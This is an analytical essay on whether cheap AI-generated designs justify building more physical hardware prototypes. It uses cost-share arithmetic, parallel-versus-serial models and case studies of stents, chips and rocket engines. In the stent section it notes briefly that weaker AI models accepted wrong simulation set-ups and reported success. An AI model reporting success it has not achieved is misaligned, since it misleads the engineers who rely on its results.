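# Whether cheap AI-generated designs increase the number of worthwhile hardware prototypes

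## Designs, prototypes and why their number matters

A prototype is a physical machine or part that engineers build to learn whether a design works before they commit to producing it. Each prototype costs money and takes time, so a team with more designs than it can afford to build has to choose among them. AI design software makes that choice harder because it can generate many more designs at little cost, while each prototype still has to be physically built and tested.

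Suppose a toolmaker needs a bracket to hold a mirror steady while the machine around it vibrates and warms up. An AI tool returns a thousand designs overnight, all of which meet the written requirements on paper. The company could build only the most promising one, build three or thirty and compare them on the bench, or in principle build all thousand. This choice hardly arose when an engineer needed weeks to draw each bracket, because there were never more than a handful to choose from. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), a study of how designers make decisions with generative AI, notes that such tools let engineers search more widely and cheaply, but that having so many designs may make it harder to select the best one.

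### The cycle of design, fabrication and testing

Engineers rarely get a machine right at the first attempt, so they design it, build it, test it, work out what went wrong and change the design. In 1969 the social scientist Herbert Simon described designing as generating alternatives and then testing them, possibly in a long series of nested cycles. Later researchers added steps they thought this left out, as *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) recounts. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto put building between design and test, and Stefan Thomke added a separate step for analysing the result.

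After the bracket is designed, a workshop has to obtain the material, cut it and inspect it. Somebody then has to mount the bracket on a vibration table, attach sensors and run the test. If the bracket shakes too much, the cause may be its shape, a bad weld or a fault in the test rig, and a redesign helps only if the engineers find out which. Loch and colleagues cite a 1977 finding by Thomas Allen that the research and development teams he observed spent an average of 77.3% of their time on experiments and analysis of the results. That figure is old and no guide to a toolmaker's budget today, but it gives a sense of how much work can remain after somebody has had an idea.

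The steps need not happen in strict order. For GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023), auditors working for the US Congress studied 14 leading product development companies and found that they worked in repeated, often overlapping cycles of modelling and simulation, validation with prototypes, and production. Data from simulations and tests went into a shared record that the product team could consult at any time, so a test result could change a design that was still being modelled.

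### Candidate designs, prototypes and branches

The thousand brackets start as *candidate designs*, which are designs that exist as files but that nobody has built. They can need considerable work before anyone can make them. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) describes quickly generating more than 80 designs for the chassis of a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, in several materials and for several manufacturing methods. The designs were useful for brainstorming and rough costing, but their geometries were far from ready for manufacture. A machined version could still need features for a machine tool to grip, and a 3D-printed one could need further work on its orientation in the printer and on temporary supports. A workshop may therefore be able to make far fewer than a thousand of the brackets as drawn.

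A prototype also differs from a design in how engineers use it. Camburn, Viswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Design prototyping methods*, a review of some 300 articles, name testing as a key feature that separates a prototype from a design concept, and they advise that every test should answer a specific question. Drezner (1992), in *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, says a prototype should generate information that helps people assess and reduce risks and make better decisions. A prototype therefore need not be a complete machine. The toolmaker can shake the bracket by itself and leave the rest of the machine unbuilt. For the same reason, a prototype that fails may still have been worth building. A writer in a NASA publication even asks why anyone would build a prototype that had no real chance of failing.

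These three works on development practice, by GAO, Camburn and Drezner, use "prototype" more broadly, to include some software or digital models. The narrower physical sense is more useful for deciding how many brackets to build. A simulated bracket uses no metal and occupies no test bench, and the toolmaker uses it mainly for *screening*, or choosing which candidate designs to build.

A *branch* is one design variant that a team builds and physically tests alongside others. A company that builds ten copies of its favourite bracket has ten prototypes but only one branch. From the copies, testers can learn how consistently the workshop makes the design and whether a failure came from the design or from a flawed piece of metal. They can also break one copy and keep another for comparison. But they learn almost nothing about whether a different shape would have done better. A prediction of "more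 prototypes" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean more branches or more copies. Cheap designs directly affect only the number of branches, since making another copy doesn't require a new design.

### Parallel and serial development

If the toolmaker can afford five brackets, it can build five different ones together, which is parallel development, or build one, learn from it and then design the next, which is *serial iteration*. Loch and colleagues count tests as serial when the findings from one feed into the design of the next, and as parallel when the team follows a fixed plan that no result can alter. Five brackets tested on five successive days therefore still count as parallel if the team had fixed all five designs beforehand.

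Most real programmes both iterate on designs and build alternatives in parallel. Camburn and colleagues represent the options as a set of concepts, each with its own number of iterations. Their examples include the extrusion head of a large 3D printer, which took nearly 40 iterations to print reliably, and a collapsible carrier, for which a team made eight alternative textile casings to compare side by side.

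Serial iteration saves money in two ways. The team can use what it learns from each failure to improve the next design. It can also stop early, without paying for a third bracket if the second works well enough. Stopping early is valuable even without the learning. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) compared schedules using a numerical model where failed trials taught the researchers nothing. Spreading the trials over two rounds was still substantially more profitable than running them all at once, though a third or fourth round added little. But serial work takes longer, so Loch and colleagues find that expensive tests favour serial work while slow tests favour parallel work. Unreliable tests also favour parallel work in their model, because each round then teaches the team less.

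A company might build several branches for two reasons. One is to end up with a better part. If the brackets differ in performance and nobody can tell beforehand which is best, the best of ten will usually beat one picked in advance. How much better it will be depends on how much the ten differ, and ten nearly identical brackets are worth little more than one. Camburn and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting controlled experiments in which groups that made several prototypes in parallel produced significantly better designs than groups that made only one. That is a good argument for building a few prototypes, but it doesn't justify building hundreds.

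The other reason is to have a working part sooner. Scherer and M. J. Peck described the aim in 1962 as making sure that at least one approach would "hit the mark at the earliest possible moment". Suppose each bracket takes three months to build and test, and only the fourth design works. A company that tries the designs one after another waits a year for a working bracket, while a company that builds all four at once waits three months. Both pay for four brackets. If the first design had worked, however, the company that built all four at once would have paid for three brackets it did not need.

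These aims lead to different stopping points. A company that only wants a working bracket quickly can stop at the first success. A company that wants the best bracket should continue as long as another branch has a fair chance of beating the best so far by enough to cover its cost. Building prototypes does not guarantee a smoother project, either. Drezner compared US weapon programmes with and without prototypes and found few significant differences in cost growth, total duration or delay. He could not separate the effect of prototyping from the many other influences on such programmes, so the prototypes may still have been useful, but the finding suggests that any benefits are hard to see in a programme's final cost and schedule.

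### Why the answer bears on AI

Developers need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, to train and run AI systems. The factories that make these chips use a few kinds of machine that are very hard to build, and improving those machines requires prototypes. Better hardware has multiplied compute per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might speed this up by taking over the research work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print their patterns. Better chips would then support better AI, which would do more of this research. But Forethought points out that hardware experiments must be done in the physical world. One can infer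 that the number of prototypes worth building, and the time each takes, would help to set the pace of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development, possibly very sharply.

### Two positions on cheap designs

Few authors have asked exactly how many prototypes cheap designs would justify. This account of the debate therefore draws on work about product development, AI in engineering and AI takeoff, and most of the people cited on either side were answering a related question.

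The first position is that cheap designs make many more branches worthwhile. Companies used to build few partly because each branch needed its own costly design work. Older economic research supports this view. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written at the research organisation RAND, Nelson favoured parallel projects for the US Air Force when it sought a large advance, when nobody knew which approach was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer's simulations of projects with very unequal payoffs also show that the best number of trials rises as the cost of each trial falls. In software, *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports that cheap code now lets teams develop several alternatives side by side, which used to be too costly. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online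 supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a fast-thinking AI could get round slow experiments by running many quick but less reliable tests in parallel, or by finding ways to build devices that perform the experiments faster.

The second position is that fabrication, shared flaws and limited testing keep the best number of prototypes small. *Predictive Prototyping* (2026) observes that physical prototyping still takes substantial fabrication time and cost, even when designs are cheap. Designs from the same AI may also share a mistake, in which case fifty brackets could all fail and the toolmaker would learn little more than from one. Similarly, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that copies of one AI researcher have highly correlated biases. He also argues that a factory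 improves through several rounds of changes and tests, and that extra researchers cannot remove the time these rounds take. On this view, the toolmaker should screen its thousand brackets by simulation and build only the best one or few. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes a precedent, in which an AI system generated several viable designs for a structural foundation but only the highest-scoring one went forward for certification.

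Some of this evidence favors one position less clearly than it seems to. The software comparison supports the first position only up to a point, because a machined bracket, unlike a working software prototype today, cannot be as cheap as a sketch. Even in software, evaluating the results has become the bottleneck. An example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits the second position rather well. Experiments on space probes are very expensive, so engineers spend a long time getting each probe exactly right and pack as many experiments into it as they can. By the same logic, if AI thinking costs little, a company might build fewer prototypes and prepare each of them better. Trammell still expects that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulator would let a factory test many changes in parallel.

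The writers on takeoff also acknowledge how uncertain they are. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, think that some technologies might not accelerate until there is more physical infrastructure for running experiments, but they call their work a rough research note. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges a lack of direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold progress back. The two sides could agree on every general principle and still give the toolmaker different advice, because they could disagree about how much of a branch's cost came from design, how well a simulation can pick out the good brackets, how often the brackets share a flaw, and how many of them the test laboratory can measure and understand in a month.

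## Which costs of a prototype AI has lowered

The cost of a branch is made up of design, fabrication and testing, and so far AI has mostly lowered the cost of design. How much this saves depends on the *design share*, the fraction of a branch's total cost spent on design. If the toolmaker pays $6,000 to design a bracket, $3,000 to have a workshop make it and $1,000 to test it, the design share is 60%. In general, the share is D / (D + F + T), where D, F and T are the costs of design, fabrication and testing. Software that removes a fraction s of the design cost lowers the branch's total cost by a fraction equal to s times the design share. Even software that designed brackets for free would only lower the cost of a branch from $10,000 to $4,000.

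This calculation requires design's share of the prototype's cost before AI software was introduced. Once design has fallen from $6,000 to $60, its share is about 1.5%. The toolmaker can use that figure to see how little remains to be saved on design, but not how much has already been saved. Most accounts from 2026 describe projects that already used AI, and they usually give dates rather than prices. The earlier share therefore has to be inferred from a few durations, which are only a rough guide to cost.

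### The price of one more design

The clearest price for a machine-generated design comes from work on a stent. Stents are small mesh tubes that doctors expand inside an artery with a balloon, and the metal strains most at the bends of the mesh. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to reduce this strain in a magnesium stent. The new design was not allowed to use more metal than the original, open less widely or shorten more as it expanded.

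Astra could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design (CAD) file and was limited to 15 simulations of about two hours each. In each round it proposed up to three designs, then used the full results to choose the next changes. It lowered the researchers' measure of strain by 32%. Tosca, a program that industry already uses to optimise shapes, improved the original by about a tenth with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Astra's model calls cost $19 in total. One of the 15 simulations tested the original stent, so each new design cost less than $1.50 in model calls.

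The $19 excludes important labor costs. A person had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success, and someone had to define which features of the stent could change. But a team does this preparation once and can reuse it for every later variant, so the tenth design costs much less than the first. This is the best argument that AI makes extra branches cheaper, because a company deciding whether to add a branch cares about the cost of one more design. Here, one more design cost a dollar or two and took two hours of computing.

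Even in this purely digital work, the team had to wait for simulation licences, which they shared with colleagues. Astra could submit three designs together, but they mostly ran one after another because the team rarely had two licences free.

The improvement is also simulated. The researchers checked an earlier Astra design in a separate, more detailed model that took 17 to 39 hours per run. That design had 25% less strain on the original measure, but only 14% less than the original stent in the detailed model. A manufacturer would still have to make and test the stent, and $19 would cover very little of that work.

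Not every part gains this much. On a much simpler problem, a single bend with four adjustable values, Starostina and colleagues found that a good conventional optimiser was competitive with the language models. If the toolmaker's bracket has only four dimensions worth changing, ordinary software could already produce variants cheaply, and the newer AI lowers the design cost by less than one would expect from the stent.

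### Small electronics

Small electronic devices are among the cheapest machines to prototype. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) describes one that the company built to test whether Astra could create a device without anyone directly editing the design. The device lets users talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a device that two OpenAI employees developed with GPT-6 Astra as a side project. Astra defined what the device needed to do, designed its case and the structure that holds the components in place, and chose the electronic parts. It also fitted a circuit board into the case and wrote the software. All this took less than a week. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

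If the design took nearly the full week and the manufacturer nearly the full month, design took up about a fifth of the time. It may have made up a larger share of the cost, since a week of two engineers' time can cost more than a few small boards and plastic cases. The report doesn't include prices or the time spent on testing. It also doesn't estimate how long the two employees would have needed without Astra, so we can't calculate how much Astra reduced the original cost.

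The device would need several more rounds of review and changes before it was ready for mass production. Astra had not always allowed for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, the details of assembly or the necessary tolerances (how much a real part may differ from its drawing). Mistakes like these can make fabrication more expensive. A case that doesn't close costs almost nothing to draw, but if nobody notices until the parts arrive, the team has to pay for another batch and may wait another month.

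People outside OpenAI have tested how well Astra designs circuit boards. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, reports that it scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench, a set of electrical engineering tasks for AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about the same but was slower and more expensive. These results are a large improvement on 2024, when Hackaday, the electronics site that published Posch's article, looked at language models and concluded that engineers might as well design their boards by hand.

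The test is independent of OpenAI, but its organisers have an interest in the results because they develop Atopile, a tool for designing boards in code, built largely for AI agents. The score also does not mean that 69 out of 100 boards would work once made. Producing a finished board layout from a circuit diagram is only one of many steps in a hardware engineer's work.

Posch sees AI as a handy shortcut for a quick prototype board in a one-off project. Most boards have to meet a higher standard, because they must cope with unusual conditions and several independent engineers must check them before a production run. A board built only for a bench test can skip much of that checking, so AI may remove a larger part of a prototype's design cost than of a product's, which would favour building more prototypes.

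The models are also improving quickly. According to 凤凰网, an unreleased OpenAI model scores 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, against 0.594 for Astra at its highest reasoning setting. The benchmark tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. The errors in the Codex device may therefore not last long. But a model could become excellent at reconstructing parts and still know too little about a particular supplier's machines, which was one of Astra's failings.

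### Rocket engines

A rocket engine is far more expensive to make than a desk gadget, and testing one requires a stand that can supply propellants and survive an explosion. LEAP 71, an engineering company based in Dubai, designs its engines with software called Noyron. Unlike Astra, which is a language model, Noyron uses physical models and design rules written by the company's engineers. They enter requirements such as the thrust and the propellants, and it calculates a complete geometry, which LEAP 71 says takes minutes. A metal 3D printer can then produce much of the engine in one piece, but the company has fired an engine only about once every four weeks.

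Even if Noyron needed half an hour for each geometry, that would be less than 0.1% of the four weeks between firings, so making the software ten times faster would not noticeably change how often LEAP 71 can test. The limit could be printing and machining, access to a test stand, the analysis of earlier firings, or how many engines the company wants to pay for, but the firing rate alone isn't enough to identify it.

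The half-hour also excludes the years that engineers spent writing Noyron. LEAP 71 can spread that cost over all the engines it generates, so each engine bears only a small part of it. How much Noyron saves on each engine is harder to judge. Teams of engineers traditionally take a long time to design a rocket engine, so design may once have been a large share of the cost, but we can't tell how large from the rate of test firings. The example does show that a company can cut the time needed to generate one geometry to almost nothing and still test only about a dozen times a year.

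### Chips

Engineers do most of the work on a new chip before anything physical exists. They describe its circuits in code, use software to help turn the code into a layout, and then send the layout to the factory, a step called *tape-out*. Design should therefore take up a much larger share of the time needed to prototype a chip than a rocket engine, and the little timing evidence available supports this.

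OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) says that initial design to tape-out took nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. The announcement also calls this "design to production", which is misleading because the factory has not yet made any chips at tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, get a longer figure of about 16 months because they count from mid-2024, when the company started hiring the team.

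Together they put tape-out in the autumn of 2025. By late June 2026, OpenAI had sample chips running in its laboratory at their intended speed and power, so fabrication and the first tests took at most about eight months. On these dates, design took at least half the time needed to get a working sample, and about two-thirds or more counting from the first hires. These are shares of time, not money, and they come from a project that already used AI. Still, they suggest that faster design could save months for a chip company, whereas it would save only minutes for LEAP 71.

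OpenAI's models made modest improvements to the circuits of the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI published the details in November 2026, and 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026) summarises them. The company began using GPT-4o, now a very old model, on the chip in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced the area of the basic circuit elements by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. Engineers confirmed the improvements while testing the manufactured chips.

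These designs are better, but their prototypes are not much cheaper. A smaller circuit can save money on every chip in a data centre, but the first sample still costs roughly the same. The nine months are also an unreliable measure of what AI saved, because OpenAI credits the speed to Broadcom's expertise and to close cooperation between its software and hardware teams, as well as to its models.

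In a collaboration with AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this amounted to about a year of normal progress in less than five months. If so, AI cut the design time for those blocks by more than half, though not necessarily for the whole processor. The comparison is with AMD's usual pace, and no second team worked on the same blocks without AI.

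AMD put some of the improved designs into a chip that it recently sent for manufacture and kept others for a future version. A chip company can combine many improved blocks in a single tape-out, so dozens of cheap designs can lead to just one prototype. The toolmaker cannot combine its thirty brackets this way because they are alternatives to one another.

Chip companies have a strong reason to work this way because fabrication is expensive. Before making the first wafer, a factory needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer. A set costs many millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. Several small test designs can share one set, so a company could build competing versions of a block side by side. But making a separate full-size chip for every variant would multiply the mask cost, which is one of the largest costs that AI design tools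 don't reduce.

Somebody also has to verify that each new circuit does what it should, because a mistake missed before fabrication can require a new set of masks. OpenAI's models help with this too, using software from Synopsys, a supplier of chip design tools, to check that a rewritten circuit still behaves like the original and to weigh its speed against its power and area. If such checks become as cheap as the designs, the cost of an additional chip design will fall. It would fall much less if an engineer still had to spend weeks checking the cheap code.

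OpenAI scored 9,881 benchmark runs in which models either improved two small open-source processors or designed them from scratch to a written specification. The models scored higher on the designs made from scratch, partly because they could leave out features such as performance counters and some additional instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that future tests will need stricter requirements, limits on area and timing checks after physical layout. A high score therefore does not yet justify paying for a set of masks to manufacture the design.

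AI has also begun to help with testing. OpenAI says earlier models helped the team bring up Jalapeño, which involves getting the first chips to run and finding their faults. The company doesn't say how much time this saved, but its account is some of the best evidence that AI can lower a cost that comes after fabrication.

### Very large machines

Computers have for some time been producing more designs for the largest scientific machines than anyone could build. A gravitational-wave detector sends laser light along arms that can be kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their relative length. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used an algorithm to search through possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. They published 50 designs that beat the best known human designs in simulation, and calculated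 that the improvement could increase the volume of the universe a detector can observe by up to 50 times. Four detectors in the world have arms of three kilometres or more, two in the United States and one each in Italy and Japan.

The contrast between plentiful designs and expensive construction is even greater for stellarators, experimental fusion devices that confine hot gas with twisted magnetic fields. The QUASR database contains nearly 370,000 stellarator designs, each with a set of magnetic coils. Conventional numerical optimisation, rather than recent AI, produced them. The largest stellarator in operation, Wendelstein 7-X in Germany, cost around a billion euros and took many years to assemble. The United States abandoned another, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, in 2008 after its costs rose sharply, in part because its complicated components had to meet very tight tolerances.

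The searches have made the initial concept for these machines very cheap, but the detailed engineering is almost as expensive as before. An entry in QUASR specifies magnetic fields and coils. Engineers still have to design the supports, the cooling, the vacuum vessel and the assembly method, and this work can be a substantial part of the budget. The same is true of an optical layout for a detector. None of these sources separates the cost of that engineering from the cost of fabrication, so there is no sound basis for stating design's share of the total as a percentage.

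CAD models like Astra might eventually reduce the cost of detailed engineering, but a fusion laboratory with free drawings would still have to buy the magnets and the building. It could test AI-generated concepts more cheaply by winding a single unusual coil or trying an optical arrangement on a table, and build the full machine only once.

### Will fabrication become cheaper too?

Astra's difficulties with tolerances and the four weeks between LEAP 71's firings both fit Keil's (2026) argument in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*. Keil expects AI to surpass human hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon, but thinks it will still have a lot of work to do after the design is finished. He published the essay in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in both AI and manufacturing and so has a financial interest in where the difficult and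 valuable work turns out to be.

Keil's main reason is that information gets lost between the digital and physical worlds. It is hard to turn a file accurately into an object and to get measurements of the object back into a computer. At the lowest of the several levels of difficulty he describes, an engineer has to find standard parts that work together and get them delivered. In 2006 SpaceX had to delay a test of its Falcon 1 rocket because it needed a capacitor, a small and ordinary component, and the only shop with one in stock was about 6,000 miles from the launch site.

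Custom parts are harder. To cut the toolmaker's bracket from a block of titanium, a machinist has to choose the block, decide how to hold it, pick the cutting tools and plan their paths. Two machinists may do this differently, and each choice can introduce errors. The bracket then has to fit into a machine. Even if every part is within its own tolerance, the assembly may not fit, because small deviations add up. Other teams and outside suppliers make many of the neighbouring parts, so somebody also has to coordinate requirements and delivery dates.

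Keil begins with his own first drone, which took him eight months to build. This is weak evidence, because he had forgotten about the parts for half of that time. His more useful evidence is a test in which he asked several leading models to help him build an interactive desk lamp. He concluded that models on their own were not quite ready for serious hardware engineering.

The argument is convincing about today's models, but it does not show that fabrication will stay expensive. Much of the work Keil describes is thinking and communicating, such as looking for a capacitor, planning the path of a cutting tool and chasing a supplier. Budgets list these tasks as costs of making the part, yet a capable AI could do much of this work. Astra failed to allow for its manufacturer's limits, but a later model that could consult the manufacturer's specifications might avoid this mistake. Whether a company's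 accounts list a cost under design or fabrication is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can reduce it.

OpenAI's hardware teams already use its models to prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. 凤凰网 reports that the amount of text the models processed for these teams grew 23-fold between February and November 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much cheaper the teams' prototypes have become.

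There is less evidence about the physical work. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five iterations the painting was remarkably good. It is impressive that a general-purpose model could do this at all, and the result makes it easier to imagine robots that load machines or mount parts for testing. But a one-millimetre error that wouldn't spoil a painting could make a bracket useless, and the experiment does not show what a robot would save in a workshop.

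Suppose that planning the machining and dealing with suppliers account for $1,000 of the $3,000 the toolmaker pays to have a bracket made. If AI took over that work as well as the design, a branch would cost about $3,000 instead of $4,000. The remaining money would pay for titanium and for time on the cutting machine and the vibration table. Better planning might save a little of that by avoiding scrapped parts, but a large reduction would require cheaper materials, faster machines or robots that do the physical work for less.

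## How many prototypes are worth paying for

If AI lowers the cost of a prototype bracket from $10,000 to $4,000, the toolmaker can buy two and a half times as many for the same money. It should keep building prototypes as long as the expected gain from the next one exceeds its cost. The average return is a poor guide to this decision, because the first few prototypes may be so valuable that the average still looks excellent after further ones have stopped being worth the money.

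The value of the next branch depends on whether the company needs one design that works or wants the best design it can get. Cheap design has a much larger effect when the company wants the best.

### When one working design is enough

Suppose the toolmaker wants a new light source for its largest machine. A working one would be worth €10 billion to the company. Each branch costs €1 billion and has a 20% chance of working. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

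The first branch adds an expected €2 billion, which is 20% of €10 billion. The second is useful only if the first fails, and the chance of that is 80%, so it adds 80% of €2 billion, or €1.6 billion. In general, if V is the value of a working design and p is the chance that a branch works, the nth branch adds

V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

because the other n − 1 branches must all fail and this one must succeed. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, states the rule in this form and advises adding approaches until the next one would cost more than this amount. For the light source, the gains are:

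| Branch | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (€ billion) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

At €1 billion each, four branches are worth building. Together they have a 59% chance of producing a working light source, so the company should accept a 41% chance of ending up with nothing. Raising the chance of success to 95% would take 14 branches, which would cost more than the light source is worth. Scherer acknowledges that some decision-makers value certainty for its own sake and will build more than the rule recommends.

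Suppose AI makes design free. If design was half the cost of a branch, each branch now costs €0.5 billion and seven are worth building. If design was a tenth of the cost, each branch still costs €0.9 billion, and the number worth building stays at four because a fifth would add only €0.82 billion. Free design justifies a fifth branch only if design was at least 18% of the cost, and a sixth only if it was at least about 35%.

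Even where the number of prototypes rises from four to seven, the extra three provide only a small part of the benefit. The company's expected profit increases by €2.5 billion, from €1.9 billion to €4.4 billion. Building the same four prototypes at the lower price would have added €2 billion, and the three extra prototypes add the other €0.5 billion.

Each halving of the cost adds about the same number of branches. With a 20% chance of success, a fall from €1 billion to €0.5 billion adds three, and a fall from €0.5 billion to €0.25 billion adds another three. This is because each added branch cuts the chance of needing another by a fifth, so the cost must also fall by a fifth to justify one more.

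The formula also limits how many branches are worth paying for. When a working design is worth 20 times the cost of a branch, as it is at €0.5 billion, no value of p justifies more than seven branches. In general, the limit is roughly V / (2.7 × the cost of a branch). To justify a hundred different prototypes, a working design would have to be worth about 270 times the cost of a branch.

Some research meets that condition. By some accounts, Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and a strip of material is very cheap compared with a working lamp. In one of Scherer's later calculations, each experiment cost $1,000 and had a 1% chance of success, and a success brought in $25,000 a year for more than two decades. If the researchers had to run all their experiments at once, the most profitable number was 108, and they would still find nothing about a third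 of the time. Building a few expensive machines is very different, because a success may be worth only ten or twenty times the cost of an attempt.

### Fighter aircraft and the cost of delay

A company whose prototypes disappoint can often spend more time and money making a mediocre design work. Nelson gave the example of a new fighter aircraft in a 1961 article.

In the example Scherer recounts, each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which would take a further $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which would take $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes only one aircraft, so it gains nothing from a second good design.

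With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million. With two, it falls to $88 million, because the better chance of avoiding an expensive finish saves more than the second prototype costs. A third raises the expected cost again but shortens the project from about 51 months to 46. If the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, three prototypes are best.

*An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development* (Hakaneson, 1967) generalizes this example into a formula for expected cost. The formula gives the same rule, except that V is now the difference between finishing a poor design and finishing a good one. In the fighter example, that difference is $80 million, made up of $50 million in money and 30 months at $1 million each. This makes the third prototype worth $11.5 million and the fourth $6.9 million. If design accounted for half of the $10 million and became free,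 the fourth would also be worth building, but the best number would remain three if design accounted for only a tenth.

Scherer objects that the example compares only parallel plans. The air force could instead build one prototype, abandon it if it was poor and start another, up to three in total. This has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes almost 66 months. On these figures, a parallel plan is better if each month of delay costs more than about half a million dollars. How many prototypes a company should build at once therefore depends heavily on how much it loses by waiting, even if AI has no effect on that loss.

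Managers rarely know V or p in advance, so the rule may be hard to use. In *Parallel and sequential R&D strategies*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1968) applied a simple model of the choice between parallel and sequential work to 14 projects. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), they combined studies of actual projects with a computer simulation. They found that managers could feasibly collect the economic data needed for the decision, and suggested that ignoring it was costly. They also gave reasons for parallel work that the formula leaves out, such as keeping an option open until the company has better information. This work suggests that managers can use the method, but projects from the 1960s don't show how companies respond when design becomes nearly free.

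### When the company wants the best design

The toolmaker's brackets may all hold the mirror, but some more steadily than others. A second working bracket is then valuable if it is steadier than the first. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) treats product development this way, as a search for the most profitable design when every test costs money. It uses extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest result in a sample tends to change as the sample grows.

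The *Gumbel distribution* is a convenient starting point for modeling the value of designs. Most values lie near a typical one, and exceptionally high values are rare but have no upper limit. Among the highest values, each increase of β, the scale of the distribution, makes a design about 2.7 times rarer. Here β is a sum of money, and it is large if the designs differ a lot in value.

With this distribution, the best of n branches is worth on average β × ln n more than a single branch, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of branches always adds about 0.69β, whether the company goes from one to two or from fifty to a hundred. The nth branch adds roughly β/n. Setting this equal to the cost of a branch, c, gives the best number:

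n* = β / c

Suppose β is $100,000 for the bracket. If each prototype costs $10,000, the toolmaker should build ten. Design was 60% of that cost, so free design reduces it to $4,000 and raises the best number to 25. In general, if design is a share s of the cost, free design multiplies the best number by 1/(1 − s). Free design therefore justifies only 11% more prototypes when the share is 10%, but ten times as many when it is 90%.

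The toolmaker spends $100,000 in both cases. Before, $60,000 of that paid for design, and afterwards all of it pays for metal, machining and testing. Orders at a workshop that makes prototypes would rise by a factor of 2.5, even though the customer's budget had not increased.

This is a much stronger response than in the light source example, where the number of worthwhile prototypes did not quite double with a design share of half. A better bracket is always possible, so the gain from each additional prototype shrinks slowly, whereas more light sources are worthless once one works.

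The multiplier depends on how common outstanding designs are. In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, a few results are far better than the rest, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of them. The expected value of the best result then grows as a power of n, which is faster than a logarithm. According to *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014), Dahan and Mendelson's model implies that if the tail is heavy, spending on tests should rise as tests become cheaper. Cheap design would then increase the total prototyping budget.

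In a *bounded* distribution, results cannot exceed some limit. A mirror can't reflect more light than falls on it, and a bracket's vibration can't drop below zero. After a few good prototypes, there is little left to gain. If every value between the worst and best possible is equally likely, the best number of prototypes grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − s), and total spending on them falls.

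The table gives the factor by which free design multiplies the best number of prototypes in each case. The last column covers the light source again. The heavy tail has an index of 0.4, so the expected best grows as n to the power 0.4.

| Design share before AI | Bounded, all values equally likely | Gumbel | Heavy tail | Light source, one success enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.19 | from 4 to 4 |
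| 50% | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 | from 4 to 7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 10 | 46 | from 4 to 14 |

The shape of the distribution hardly matters when design is 10% of the cost, because making design free then changes little whatever the shape. When design is 90% of the cost, free design leads to between three and 46 times as many worthwhile prototypes, depending on the distribution.

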